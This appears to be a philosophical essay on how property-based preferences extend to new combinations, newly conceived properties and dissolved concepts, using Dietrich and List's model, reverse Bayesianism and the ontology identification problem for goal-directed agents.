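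An agent can also rank new combinations of properties without measuring anything, by using a lexicographic rule. She ranks the properties by importance and compares two options on the most important one. If they tie, she compares them on the next, and so on, the way a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Dietrich and List attribute a lexicographic version of property-based preference to the logicians Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu, and note that it is a special case of their own model.

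*Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (2019) gives the example of a car buyer who considers body first, then make, then colour. She prefers sedans to trucks, Toyotas to Chevrolets and white to blue. She therefore prefers a blue Toyota sedan to a white Chevrolet sedan, because she compares make before colour. Price is not on her list, so she is indifferent between two black Chevrolet trucks with different prices.

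For properties that an option either has or lacks, this rule is equivalent to giving the properties weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011) point out in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*. With ten properties, the top one weighs 512 and the other nine together weigh 511. Someone with a severe nut allergy may well rank food this way, with "contains no nuts" at the top. It is less plausible that the shopper ranks fruit this way, because she would have to choose one she can eat without tools over one with all nine other properties. The rule is therefore a poor default for an observer who knows only the order of an agent's concerns, even though it settles every comparison.

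### When properties depend on one another

Separability fails for some ordinary preferences. A diner may prefer fish to steak, but steak with red wine to fish with red wine. An observer who ignores the wine because both meals include it will predict the same ranking with and without wine, and will be wrong in one of the two cases.

Philosophers have argued that values often work like this. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore holds that "the value of a whole must not be assumed" to equal the sum of the values of its parts. He calls a whole organic when its value differs from that sum. His main example is the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thinks has great value, even though the object has little value if nobody perceives it and consciousness may have little by itself.

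This example is a problem for adding up fixed amounts of value, but it does not by itself violate separability, because the whole ranks above each of its parts and two positive weights would produce the same order. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) describes two cases from Moore that are harder to reconcile with separability. A wrongdoer's suffering under punishment is bad, but Moore thought that wickedness followed by punishment could be less bad than wickedness alone. Pleasure is good, but suffering that someone else takes pleasure in seems at least as bad as the same suffering without that pleasure. In both cases, adding the same property improves one bundle and fails to improve another.

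The philosopher Jonathan Dancy reaches a similar conclusion in his holism about reasons, which holds that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may count in the opposite direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it or a reason not to. Dancy contrasts reasons with items on a kitchen scale, where a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is in the pan.

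Moore holds that a part keeps exactly the value it had outside the whole and that the extra value belongs to the whole, while Dancy holds that the weight of the consideration itself changes. This disagreement doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to know how someone ranks bundles, because on either view a bundle's place in the ranking can depend on the combination.

The reason-based model can accommodate some of Dancy's cases without giving up separability, because which properties are salient can vary. Dancy suggests that a promise made under coercion may be no reason to do what one promised. The model can represent this by making the promise no longer salient when there was coercion. A remark that is worse for being funny is harder to accommodate. If $\{\text{funny}\}$ ranks above the empty bundle, a separable relation makes funniness an advantage wherever it is salient. At a funeral,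 funniness could stop being salient, but the remark would be worse only if another property, such as being disrespectful, counted against it.

### The price of finer descriptions

Bringing in disrespect is one version of a common defence of separability, which is that the apparent counterexamples rely on bad descriptions of the properties. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, discusses a runner who treats heat and rain each as a reason to stay at home, but minds the two together less than either alone. Her ranking of runs by heat and rain would not be separable. Tucker replies that heat and rain matter to her only because they make running miserable. If the bundles contain misery instead of heat and rain, the reversal disappears. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, similarly objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. Crisp thinks it is hard to deny that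 causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action.

This defence works well for the runner. An observer still has to find out how miserable it is to run in hot rain, but that is a question about running, not about the runner's values, and going out once is enough to answer it.

The defence has a bigger drawback when the combination matters for its own sake. Heathwood reports that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman answers the case of malicious pleasure by arguing that "being pleased" is too thin a description to have any value. On his view, only being pleased by some particular fact is good or bad, so the malicious pleasure has no good part. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* also denies that such pleasure is an organic unity, by appeal to "evaluative inadequacy". This may be the right account of value, but it makes pleasure in a friend's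 success and pleasure in a rival's failure different properties with different weights, so an observer who knows how someone values one can infer nothing about the other.

At the extreme, one could introduce a separate property for every bundle, such as "sweet and healthy but not cheap". Each option would have exactly one of these properties, so weights could represent any complete and transitive ranking. With ten original properties, the observer would have to find 1,023 weights, with the empty bundle's weight set to zero. A combination the agent had never considered would have no weight, so the papaya again could not be ranked. A compromise is to add weights only for pairs of properties, such as fish with red wine. This requires 55 weights, 10 for the single properties and 45 for the pairs, and assumes that larger groups have no further effects.

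Tucker has another way to keep addition, which is to let the weights vary with the context. Suppose that benefiting Bert counts for 10 when only he can benefit, that the same is true of Ernie, and that benefiting both counts for 18. Tucker proposes that each benefit reduces the weight of the other to 9, and $9 + 9 = 18$. Such changes can also alter rankings. Suppose a third, unrelated benefit always counts for 9. If Bert gets nothing, benefiting Ernie is better than providing the third benefit, by 10 to 9. If Bert benefits anyway, providing the third benefit is better, because $10 + 9 = 19$, which is more than 18.

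Dalia Drai has objected that holists who use a scale have no principled way to assign the weights things have apart from any context. Tucker answers that one can work backwards from judgments about which acts are permissible, as scientists infer hidden quantities from their effects. This is a reasonable way to explain known cases, but an observer can use it to predict a new one only with a rule for how weights change. A benefit that weighs 10 units on its own might lose one unit for every additional person, so that benefiting three people counts for 24. Or it might lose a tenth of its weight each time, which makes the total 24.3. Both rules fit the case of Bert and Ernie, but only under the second does benefiting three people outweigh an opposing reason of 24.2 units.

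Separability can hold for some properties even if holism is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holism is a claim about what is possible, and is compatible with some considerations counting the same way in every actual case. An observer can therefore test separability for particular properties. In Dietrich and List's test, the observer finds two options, adds the same properties to both, and checks that the agent's preference between them stays the same as long as her motivational state does. The diner fails this test when the added property is red wine. If he passes it when the added property is a high price, the observer can ignore a price that two dinners share, but not a wine they share, and can predict his choice between two expensive dinners from his choice between cheap versions of the same two.

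## When an agent conceives of a new property

The papaya was a new combination of properties that the shopper already cared about. Air freight, by contrast, is a property she has no opinion about until she hears that some fruit travels by plane. An observer could not have asked for her opinion before then without giving her the idea.

### Newly salient or newly conceived

In Dietrich and List's model, preferences change when properties become salient or stop being salient. A property can become salient in two different ways. A man who has always known that some food is healthy may start to care about this after having gallstones. A customer in a cake shop may hear of vegan food for the first time and find that she cares about it. In both cases, the model adds one property to the motivational state and derives the new preferences from the same weighing relation.

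This is reasonable for the man, who could have compared healthy meals with rich ones long before he fell ill. But it also implies that the customer already ranked {sweet, vegan} against {sweet} before she could think about vegan cake.

Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, describes four levels of awareness that help separate such cases. As he wrote, he was attending to a question about rationality, and he also believed that there was milk in his fridge, though he wasn't thinking about it. He had no opinion on whether most residents of Kathmandu keep milk in their fridges, but could easily have formed one. The ancient Egyptians could not have formed an opinion about which smartphone has the longest battery life, because they lacked the concepts. A property that is not salient to an agent may be like the milk in Bradley's fridge, the milk in Kathmandu or the smartphone's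 battery life. Only in the first case does she already have a view that salience could activate.

On the dispositional reading of the weighing relation, the customer might still have ranked the bundles in advance. She might be disposed to prefer vegan cake before she has heard of it, just as a sugar lump is soluble before anyone puts it in water. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) defends a similar view of belief. Suppose you are staying with Bob and his landlord, and it has never occurred to you that anyone else might live there. You run the kitchen tap, and someone in the shower complains that they are a tenant with rights, just like Bob. You would be mildly surprised if this were your first visit to a large shared house, but astonished if you had often stayed in the flat and knew both men well. Mahtani explains the difference by saying that you already had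 an attitude towards the possibility of another tenant.

However, you already had the concept of a tenant, and Mahtani sets aside cases that involve radically new concepts. Bradley also objects that a disposition may not amount to an attitude. Suppose someone who has never heard of quetzals would accept an even bet on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". This person is disposed to bet that quetzals can fly, but the disposition is no reason to believe it. Similarly, the customer might be disposed to pick any cake with an unfamiliar label. That would predict her first choice without showing that she values vegan food. Her disposition may also depend on who tells her about vegan food. If an animal-rights campaigner would win her over and a dairy farmer would put her off, there may be no fact about how she ranks the bundles until one of them speaks to her.

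On the judgment reading, she can't have judged vegan cake better before she could think of it, but her older judgments may imply that it is better. If she has always thought animal suffering bad, and cares about vegan food only as a way to reduce it, then a cake's being vegan is a new sign of something she already valued. She can use her old ranking to compare the cakes once she knows how much suffering each involves. She can't use it this way if she comes to object to the use of animals even when they don't suffer.

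### What the old ranking settles

Even if she values vegan food for its own sake, some of her old preferences may carry over. Dietrich and List's second axiom requires her preference between two options to stay the same when neither has any of the newly salient properties. If we apply the axiom to newly conceived properties as well, her preferences among cakes that are not vegan must stay the same.

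Suppose she has so far cared only about sweetness and health, and ranks the four bundles in the same order as the agent with the four cakes, with {healthy} above {sweet}. She prefers a yoghurt cake, which is healthy but not sweet, to a butter cake, which is sweet but unhealthy. Neither is vegan, so she should still prefer the yoghurt cake after she conceives of the new property. A sweet, unhealthy cake made with margarine used to tie with the butter cake. Its bundle is now {sweet, vegan}, and the axiom does not restrict where it ranks.

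Three properties allow 28 pairs of bundles. The axiom preserves the 6 comparisons among non-vegan bundles, which leaves 22 undetermined. If her weighing relation is separable, the 6 comparisons among vegan bundles follow too, and cancelling shared properties reduces the remaining 16 to 9. If each property also has a fixed weight, she needs only one more number, the weight of being vegan, which none of these assumptions supplies. For example, if health has a weight of 4 and sweetness a weight of 3, the margarine cake beats the yoghurt cake exactly when being vegan has a weight above 1.

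When used as a rule of this kind, the weaker axiom also has an awkward dependence on how the new property is described. The customer might think of it as "contains animal products" instead of "vegan". The vegan cakes would then be the ones that lack the new property, so the axiom would protect comparisons among them and let her reverse her preference between the yoghurt cake and the butter cake. If both descriptions became salient, every cake would have one of the new properties, and the axiom would protect no comparisons. The stronger axiom behind separability avoids this problem because it protects comparisons between any two cakes that are alike in the new respect.

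### Keeping old beliefs in proportion

Economists have proposed a similar rule of conservation for beliefs. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced reverse Bayesianism, which tells people who become aware of new possibilities to keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. If $P$ gives someone's probabilities before the change and $P^+$ gives them afterwards, then

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}$$

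Bradley gives the example of a race between two horses, Speedy and Steady, in which you learn that a third horse is also running. Suppose you had given Speedy a probability of 0.6 and Steady 0.4. If you now give the newcomer 0.1, the rule requires 0.54 for Speedy and 0.36 for Steady. The rule doesn't determine the newcomer's probability, just as Dietrich and List's axiom doesn't determine where the customer ranks the margarine cake.

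The economists' model is equally conservative about values. In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, Vierø (2021) explains that a discovery leaves the utility of known risks unchanged, but the decision maker does not know what utility she will get from consequences she has yet to discover. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) let her assign a utility to an unspecified consequence, "none of the above". This utility represents her attitude to the unknown, which may be fear or excitement. In their example, each of two medicines may succeed, fail or have some unforeseen effect. This gives nine possible states, only four of which the patient can fully describe.

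This number can explain why a nervous patient chooses the older medicine. But it is the same for every consequence she has not thought of, so she cannot use it to rank a particular side effect once she discovers it.

Mahtani identifies a problem with even the conservative part of reverse Bayesianism. Suppose you hear singing from the shower at Bob's flat, and give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so "the singer is a tenant" also has a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If the probabilities of "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" must keep the same ratio, they must stay equal, which leaves a probability of zero for the other tenant.

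One might restrict the rule to some pairs of propositions, but Mahtani's second example makes it hard to say which. You are about to see the toss of a fair coin and assume that the tails side shows a lion. Heads, tails and "lion" each have a probability of 0.5. You then realise that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Formally, this is just like the case of the flat, but the sensible responses differ. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, they are:

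| | First old possibility | Second old possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | landlord: 0.4 | Bob: 0.4 | another tenant: 0.2 |
| Coin | heads: 0.5 | lion: 0.3 | Stonehenge: 0.2 |

In the flat, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely. With the coin, heads and tails do, and only the lion loses probability.

Bradley accepts the objection and adopts a reply from Joe Roussos, that an agent must decide how the old possibilities correspond to the new ones before applying the rule. The other tenant adds a new possibility, whereas Stonehenge divides the old possibility of tails. Bradley admits that the theory still needs grounds for choosing one correspondence over another. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos therefore separates revising what someone is aware of from extending their beliefs to it, and argues that the revision needs a theory first.

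The customer has to make the same kind of decision about her bundles. Her old ranking of {healthy} over {sweet} might carry over to non-vegan cakes, vegan cakes, or both. Suppose she grew up in a household that ate only vegan food but never used the word. It would be odd for her to keep the old ranking for butter cakes, which she has never tasted, and reconsider it for the vegan cakes she knows.

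Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives counterexamples of another kind, in which a new idea is evidence about the old possibilities. You expect a cinema to show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than before.

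A defender of reverse Bayesianism can say that you should have worked this out already. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the inference was missing a step until you had the idea of language difficulty. Bradley instead proposes to model the inference as a separate step, after an initial response that preserves the old ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing seems to prompt the second step. An observer predicting a choice can largely ignore this dispute, because on either view the ratios may have changed by the time of the choice. The customer's old preferences may also change. Thinking about vegan food may lead her to ask how hens live, and this could change her view of two cakes that both contain eggs.

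### Why conceiving is not just learning

The customer could not have assigned prior probabilities to outcomes she had never conceived of, so Dietrich and List's objection about prior probabilities applies if a defender of fixed preferences says that she has simply received information. Dietrich and List also point out that new information could reverse a preference only if, by Bayes's rule, it made the good outcomes of one option less likely relative to those of the other.

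They add that Bayesian learning rules out possibilities permanently, so someone who switches back and forth between two preferences would need an ever larger stock of finely described outcomes to learn about. This is a good argument about salience, which comes and goes, as with the dinner guest who forgets his manners whenever he smells chocolate. It is weaker for newly conceived properties, because people seldom lose a concept soon after gaining it. The stronger argument for these properties is that the customer had no earlier probability to revise.

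For example, someone tells an agent buying a cake, "This cake may or may not be vegan." The statement is true of every cake, so it would leave a Bayesian's probabilities unchanged. But if she had never thought about whether a cake is vegan, hearing it may well change which cake she buys.

Unawareness can also show in behaviour. *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont, 2017) describes Hal, who will buy a phone in six months and must tell his mother now which one to get. If he is only uncertain about prices, he can leave instructions that cover every combination of prices. If he suspects there are phones he has never heard of, he may reject every such plan and pay to postpone the choice. Piermont proves that, in his model, someone unwilling to commit to any plan must be aware that they are unaware of something. The test does not detect people who are unaware of something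 but don't suspect it. For example, the day before she heard of vegan food, the customer might happily have ordered butter cakes for the next ten years.

de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that it cannot handle such cases. On de Canson's view, people who become more aware get better at telling possibilities apart, and there is nothing defective about a catch-all proposition such as "something else". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all whose content she cannot specify. Even if de Canson is right, a probability for "some cake has a feature I would care about if I knew of it" would not tell the customer how much to care about vegan food.

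### Choosing an experience one cannot yet imagine

Sometimes people know that a choice will reveal something they cannot yet evaluate. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can find out what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she values. Having a first child may be both. Paul argues that when the value of a choice depends on such an experience, the usual principles of rational choice give no guidance, because the person cannot assign a value to the outcome.

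A prospective parent has the concept of parenthood and may have thought about it for years. The property could already be salient to her on Dietrich and List's simplest account of salience, but not on the account that requires vivid understanding.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that Paul's cases are best understood as anticipated awareness growth. The prospective parent does not know what all the possible outcomes are, let alone which one will occur. She may discover a kind of tiredness in which she can still function reasonably well, a possibility she had not considered. Or she may discover that her enjoyment of her child's company depends on how sociable the child is, a property that divides up possibilities she had already considered.

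They part ways with Paul over whether she can choose rationally. She can ask how someone exactly like her, except more aware, would value the outcome, and defer to that person. If she is unsure of the answer, she can take an average. Let $v_i^+$ be the value functions she thinks she might have once she is more aware. Her present value for an outcome $o$ should then be

$$v(o) = \sum_i P(v_i^+) \, v_i^+(o)$$

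Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that her more aware self would value parenthood at 10 and a 40% chance that her more aware self would value it at −5. Its value to her now is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-5) = 4$, so she should choose it over a childless life with a value of 3. The formula assumes that only her awareness will change, that her probabilities for the relevant events will stay the same, and that she doesn't mind which values she ends up with.

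The first of these assumptions is demanding, since parenthood often changes people in other ways. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she need defer only to the future selves she regards as more enlightened. To estimate the probabilities, they suggest observing similar people who have had the experience and recalling how earlier decisions of the same type turned out. Someone whose career changes have mostly brought pleasant surprises has some reason to expect another from the next change. They treat a general attitude to the unknown, like the utility of "none of the above", as a last resort.

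This is sensible advice for someone who must decide now. It also suggests that an observer could predict the customer's response to vegan food from the responses of similar people who already know about it. But the formula takes the values of the more aware self as inputs. When the customer becomes that self, she still has to decide how much being vegan counts, and she can no longer defer to someone more aware.

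### Deciding what to care about

In the cases so far, new properties simply started to matter to people, but people can also decide whether to let a property matter. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020) models such decisions, building on Dietrich and List's framework. For example, an employer who realizes that race affects her hiring may decide to ignore it in future.

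Let $M_t$ be the set of properties that affect the agent's choices at time $t$, and $A_t$ the set of properties she becomes aware of before the next period. She can add or remove only properties in $A_t$, so she can choose any new set $M$ with

$$M_t \setminus A_t \subseteq M \subseteq M_t \cup A_t$$

The agent picks the set of properties that ranks highest in her meta-preference, which is her ranking of the sets she might care about. This ranking may reflect her moral values or her wish to justify her choices consistently. It may also reflect motivated reasoning, as when someone who likes meat decides to ignore its effect on the environment.

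The order in which people become aware of things can then matter a great deal. Boissonnet and colleagues describe two voters who share the same weighing relation:

$$\{\text{right-wing}\} > \{\text{right-wing, corrupt}\} > \emptyset > \{\text{corrupt}\}$$

They also share a meta-preference. Each would most like to care only about corruption, then about both corruption and ideology, then only about ideology, and finally about neither. Suppose neither property affects their choices at first. One voter becomes aware of ideology and starts to care about it. When she later becomes aware of corruption, she can add it but cannot drop ideology, so she ends up caring about both. The other voter becomes aware of corruption first and starts to care about it. When he later becomes aware of ideology, he decides not to care about it.

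If a corrupt right-wing candidate now stands against an honest left-wing one, she prefers the right-wing candidate and he prefers the left-wing one. They have become aware of the same two properties and differ only in the order in which they did so.

The model also rules out some histories. Suppose a diner first cares only about price, then about price, vegan food and local food, and finally about price and vegan food. At the first change she could have added only the vegan concern, so adding both shows that her meta-preference ranked the set of all three concerns above the set of price and vegan food. She could later have kept all three, so dropping local food shows the opposite ranking, which is impossible if her meta-preference is fixed. Yet people do sometimes try out a new concern and find that it isn't worth the trouble, which suggests that meta-preferences can change with experience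 too.

Boissonnet and colleagues keep the weighing relation fixed. They call this a strong assumption but need it, because an observer could otherwise explain any change in choices by saying that the agent had changed her attitude to a property. With the relation fixed, both voters must have ranked {right-wing, corrupt} above the empty bundle before either had thought about corruption. The customer in the cake shop has to decide whether being vegan should count and how much, but in their model she can decide only whether it counts.

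## When a salient property dissolves

The customer in the cake shop gained a property, but the shopper who buys fruit for its cooling effect on the four humours loses one when she accepts modern physiology, although her ranking of bundles still includes it. What happens to her preferences depends on what, if anything, meets the property's application conditions in the new world model. The new model may describe the same property in other terms, as quantum physics seems to do with temperature. It may divide the property into several that the old conditions did not separate, as relativity does with mass. Or nothing may meet the conditions, as when someone who has always tried to do what God wills stops believing in God.

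In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that people have treated several problems of very different difficulty as one. The reason-based model also gives a different result for each of these problems.

### Temperature without atoms

The formula derives the agent's preference between two options from the weighing relation and the options' salient bundles alone, whatever the properties in those bundles consist of. If a new world model gives every option the same salient bundle as the old one did, and the weighing relation stays the same, all the agent's preferences stay the same. The agent in de Blanc's example, which aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, can therefore keep its preferences after learning quantum physics, as long as it can still tell which outcomes have the region at that temperature.

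Whether the agent can tell depends on its application conditions for temperature. If its condition for a region being at 20 degrees is that a thermometer there reads 20, the agent only needs to find thermometers in its new model. If the condition is that the region's atoms move with a certain average energy, the agent needs to find atoms, which the new model may not contain. In the classical model, both conditions held in the same outcomes, so the agent had no reason to choose between them.

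Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when a concept is certain to carry over to another model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities they infer rather than observe. Each agent's variable must explain the whole connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so that once the agent knows its value, learning $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses, if and only if she could work out her variable's value from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone.

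Temperature is their standard example. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of two separate chunks of gas in thermal equilibrium. Both chunks have the same temperature, so either one reveals it, and nothing else connects them. The proof has two parts:

1. Any information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share has to be contained in Bob's variable, since that variable explains the whole connection between them. If Alice can work out her variable from either set of observations, it is part of this shared information, so Bob's variable determines it.
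2. Bob is free to use $X_1$ itself as his variable, or $X_2$. If Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to work it out from each set alone.

The theorem also holds approximately, which favours coarse properties over precise ones. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is nearly fair, either batch is almost certainly enough to tell which side it favours, but not its exact bias. An agent who cares which side the coin favours can therefore expect to find that property in any model that explains why the batches are alike.

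This is the best formal argument that some properties survive a change of world model, but Wentworth and Lorell note that a variable of the required kind does not always exist. Their two agents must also agree about the observations in question, though they may disagree about others, whereas scientists often replace a theory because it predicted badly. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a blog post about this line of research, criticizes it for having too few worked examples and connecting the mathematics to them too loosely.

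An agent may also not care about the thing that replaces the old variable. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values refer to, raises the case of someone who values the happiness of ghosts when there are no ghosts. Suppose a family believes that a ghost's mood causes both the creaking in the attic and the cold in the cellar, and that they can tell the mood from either one. They then learn that the north wind causes both. As the theorem guarantees, the ghost's supposed mood is a function of the wind, angry when the wind blows from the north and content otherwise. But this translation turns the family's wish for a contented ghost into a wish that the wind not blow from the north, which they may not care about.

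### Diamond, mass and persons

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI safety, describes a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. The agent then discovers protons and neutrons. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. The old definition does not settle whether a diamond of carbon-14 counts.

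Two new properties could replace "carbon". One is having six protons, and the other is having six protons and six neutrons. Ordinary diamond has both properties and a lump of iron has neither, so the agent still ranks diamond above iron. The carbon-14 diamond has only the first. It could go in any of five places in the new ranking: above ordinary diamond, level with it, between ordinary diamond and iron, level with iron, or below iron. The agent may have ranked the two diamonds level before, but only because it could not tell them apart.

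More generally, suppose an agent preferred options with a property $P$, and the new model replaces $P$ with $P_1$ and $P_2$, which an option can have together or separately. The old preference carries over only as

$$\{P_1, P_2\} > \emptyset$$

Of the 75 ways to rank four bundles, 31 satisfy this condition. If we also require that adding either property never makes a bundle worse, 11 still remain. Weights don't determine a single ranking either. If $P$ had a weight of 10, the weights of $P_1$ and $P_2$ should add up to 10, but they could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 each.

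The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newton's term "mass" split in this way. Newton took a body's mass to be the same for every observer, and its momentum to be its mass times its velocity. In relativity, no single quantity fits both descriptions. Rest mass is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass, which grows with speed, gives momentum when multiplied by velocity. Field held that nothing about Newton's use of the word determined which of the two he meant. Suppose an engineer who prefers lighter objects has to choose between two. One is at rest and has a mass of 1.1 kilograms. The other has a rest mass of 1 kilogram, but it is moving at 60% of the speed of light, so its relativistic mass is 1.25 kilograms. She should choose the moving object if she cares about rest mass, and the stationary one if she cares about relativistic mass.

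Few engineers will ever face this choice, because even at the Earth's orbital speed the two masses differ by only about five parts in a billion. An agent can tolerate a split for a long time if each of its options has both new properties or neither.

Duplication can split the property of being the same person. Derek Parfit made such cases famous in 1984. Suppose a machine scans a traveller, destroys her body and builds two copies in different cities, each with all her memories and plans. She has always preferred journeys that she survives. After this one, two people will remember her life and carry on her plans, instead of one. Parfit argued that psychological connection is what matters in survival, so having two successors is about as good as having one. He may well be right, but his argument is about what she should value. Her old ranking covered only journeys with one survivor or none,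 so it is equally compatible with the view that duplication is as bad as death.

Arbital uses chimpanzees to make the same point. People are used to caring about whole human minds. Once they think of minds as made up of parts and abilities, they have to decide how much to care about an animal that has some of these and lacks others, such as recursive language. Knowing every fact about chimpanzee brains would not settle this question. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions is answering it, whether or not they notice.

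### When nothing is healthy

Recall the agent with the four cakes, who ranks the bundles

$$\{S, H\} > \{H\} > \{S\} > \emptyset$$

Suppose that by a healthy cake she meant one that balances the humours. She now learns that there are no humours, so "healthy" holds of nothing. Later she reads Democritus, who held that sweetness exists only by convention and that in reality there are only atoms and the void. She concludes that "sweet" holds of nothing either. If both properties stay in her motivational state throughout, the cakes have the following salient bundles (the columns describe the cakes as she first saw them):

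| What she believes | Sweet and healthy | Healthy only | Sweet only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some cakes are sweet and some healthy | $\{S, H\}$ | $\{H\}$ | $\{S\}$ | $\emptyset$ |
| No cake is healthy | $\{S\}$ | $\emptyset$ | $\{S\}$ | $\emptyset$ |
| No cake is healthy or sweet | $\emptyset$ | $\emptyset$ | $\emptyset$ | $\emptyset$ |

Dietrich and List do not discuss this case, but their definitions imply what she will prefer. In the second row, her preferences depend only on sweetness, just as they would if health were not salient, so she reverses her preference between the cake that was only healthy and the one that was only sweet. The second axiom leads to the same result, because adding health to her motivational state cannot change her preference between cakes that all lack it.

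In the third row, every cake has the empty bundle, so by the first axiom she is indifferent between all four. More generally, however many salient properties an agent has, if none of them holds of anything, then $M_x = M_y = \emptyset$ for all options $x$ and $y$, and so $x \sim_M y$. An agent usually becomes indifferent between all options gradually, since each property that turns out to be empty halves the maximum number of levels into which she can sort them.

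Dietrich and List's 2016 paper excludes properties that nothing ever has, but this is a minor technical obstacle, since they say the restriction is for convenience and easy to lift. Their 2012 paper also counts a set of properties as a bundle only if some option has all of them. So once no cake is healthy, the weighing relation no longer includes $\{H\}$ or $\{S, H\}$. The cake eater may still think that a healthy cake would be best, but the formalism can no longer represent this opinion or distinguish her from someone who has stopped caring about health.

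Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor and goes to church every Sunday, then loses her faith. Suppose that "willed by God" and "helps others" were both salient to her, and that helping the poor had both properties but going to church had only the first. Going to church now has the same empty bundle of salient properties as staying at home, while helping the poor still has the second property. The model therefore implies that she may stop going to church but keep helping the poor. This fits Pärnpuu's observation that people usually have several grounds for what they do. Someone who disapproves of theft because they were once robbed, dislike dishonesty and fear punishment will probably still disapprove if one of these grounds disappears.

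Pärnpuu adds that the former believer might keep helping the poor on a new basis, such as a moral theory of the common good. The model can represent this if the common good was already salient to her or becomes salient. If God's will was the only thing that ever mattered to her and nothing replaces it, the model implies that she is indifferent between feeding the poor and ignoring them.

### Rankings made when some options had the property

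The cake eater formed her view of unhealthy cakes when she thought other cakes were healthy. The formula applies this view unchanged when she thinks no cake could be healthy. This does no harm in her case, because she prefers the sweeter of two cakes whether both are healthy or both are unhealthy.

It can go badly wrong for other people. Suppose a believer ranks ways of spending an evening as follows:

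$$\{\text{willed by God, pleasant}\} > \{\text{willed by God}\} > \emptyset > \{\text{pleasant}\}$$

She is glad of any pleasure that God wills, but thinks other pleasures draw people away from God. When she loses her faith, no evening counts as willed by God any more, so only the last two bundles remain. The model implies that she should now prefer a dull evening to a pleasant one. This seems clearly wrong, since she distrusted those pleasures only because she thought they drew people away from a God she no longer believes in.

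The result also depends on how she described her options. Suppose she thought that God forbids every evening that he does not will, and had "forbidden by God" as her salient property instead. The same preferences would then give the ranking

$$\{\text{pleasant}\} > \emptyset > \{\text{forbidden}\} > \{\text{forbidden, pleasant}\}$$

Once she stops believing, nothing is forbidden, and she should prefer the pleasant evening. The two descriptions gave the same preferences while she believed in God, but they give opposite ones afterwards. The axiom alone does not determine which description she should use.

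This cannot happen if her weighing relation is separable. A pleasant evening then ranks above a dull one when God wills both if and only if it does so when he wills neither, so either description leads to the same preference between them. Without separability, an agent can't delete a dissolved property and assume the rest of the ranking still holds.

The believer could also describe her options more finely. If she disliked some pleasures because they draw people away from God, then "draws one away from God" should be a separate property, and it dissolves along with "willed by God". She is left with the bundles $\{\text{pleasant}\}$ and $\emptyset$. She may never have compared these two, because every pleasant evening she considered was either willed by God or a distraction from him. The finer description removes the wrong answer but may leave her with no answer, as with the papaya.

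### Is universal indifference the right result?

When the property someone cares about turns out not to exist, sometimes they clearly have no reason left to prefer one option to another. Pärnpuu mentions a system whose goal is to find a person's sister, when the person has no sister. No place is better to look than any other. Similarly, if someone cared only about the happiness of ghosts, it is hard to see why they would prefer one ghostless world to another. *The Pointers Problem* likewise holds that human values are defined within people's world models, so asking whether those values are satisfied in the real world is what programmers call a type error, which means applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing.

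The closest case in Dietrich and List's own work is Coco, who takes any fruit indifferently when no chocolate is on offer. Nobody would call this a mistake, but nothing is salient to Coco at those dinners, whereas the person who valued the happiness of ghosts may care about it as much as ever. Being indifferent between two options because they are equally good also differs from having no view about them. An agent in an ontological crisis has to resolve it before it can make plans. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can follow any plan, and has no reason to prefer a future in which it has worked out what its old goals mean.

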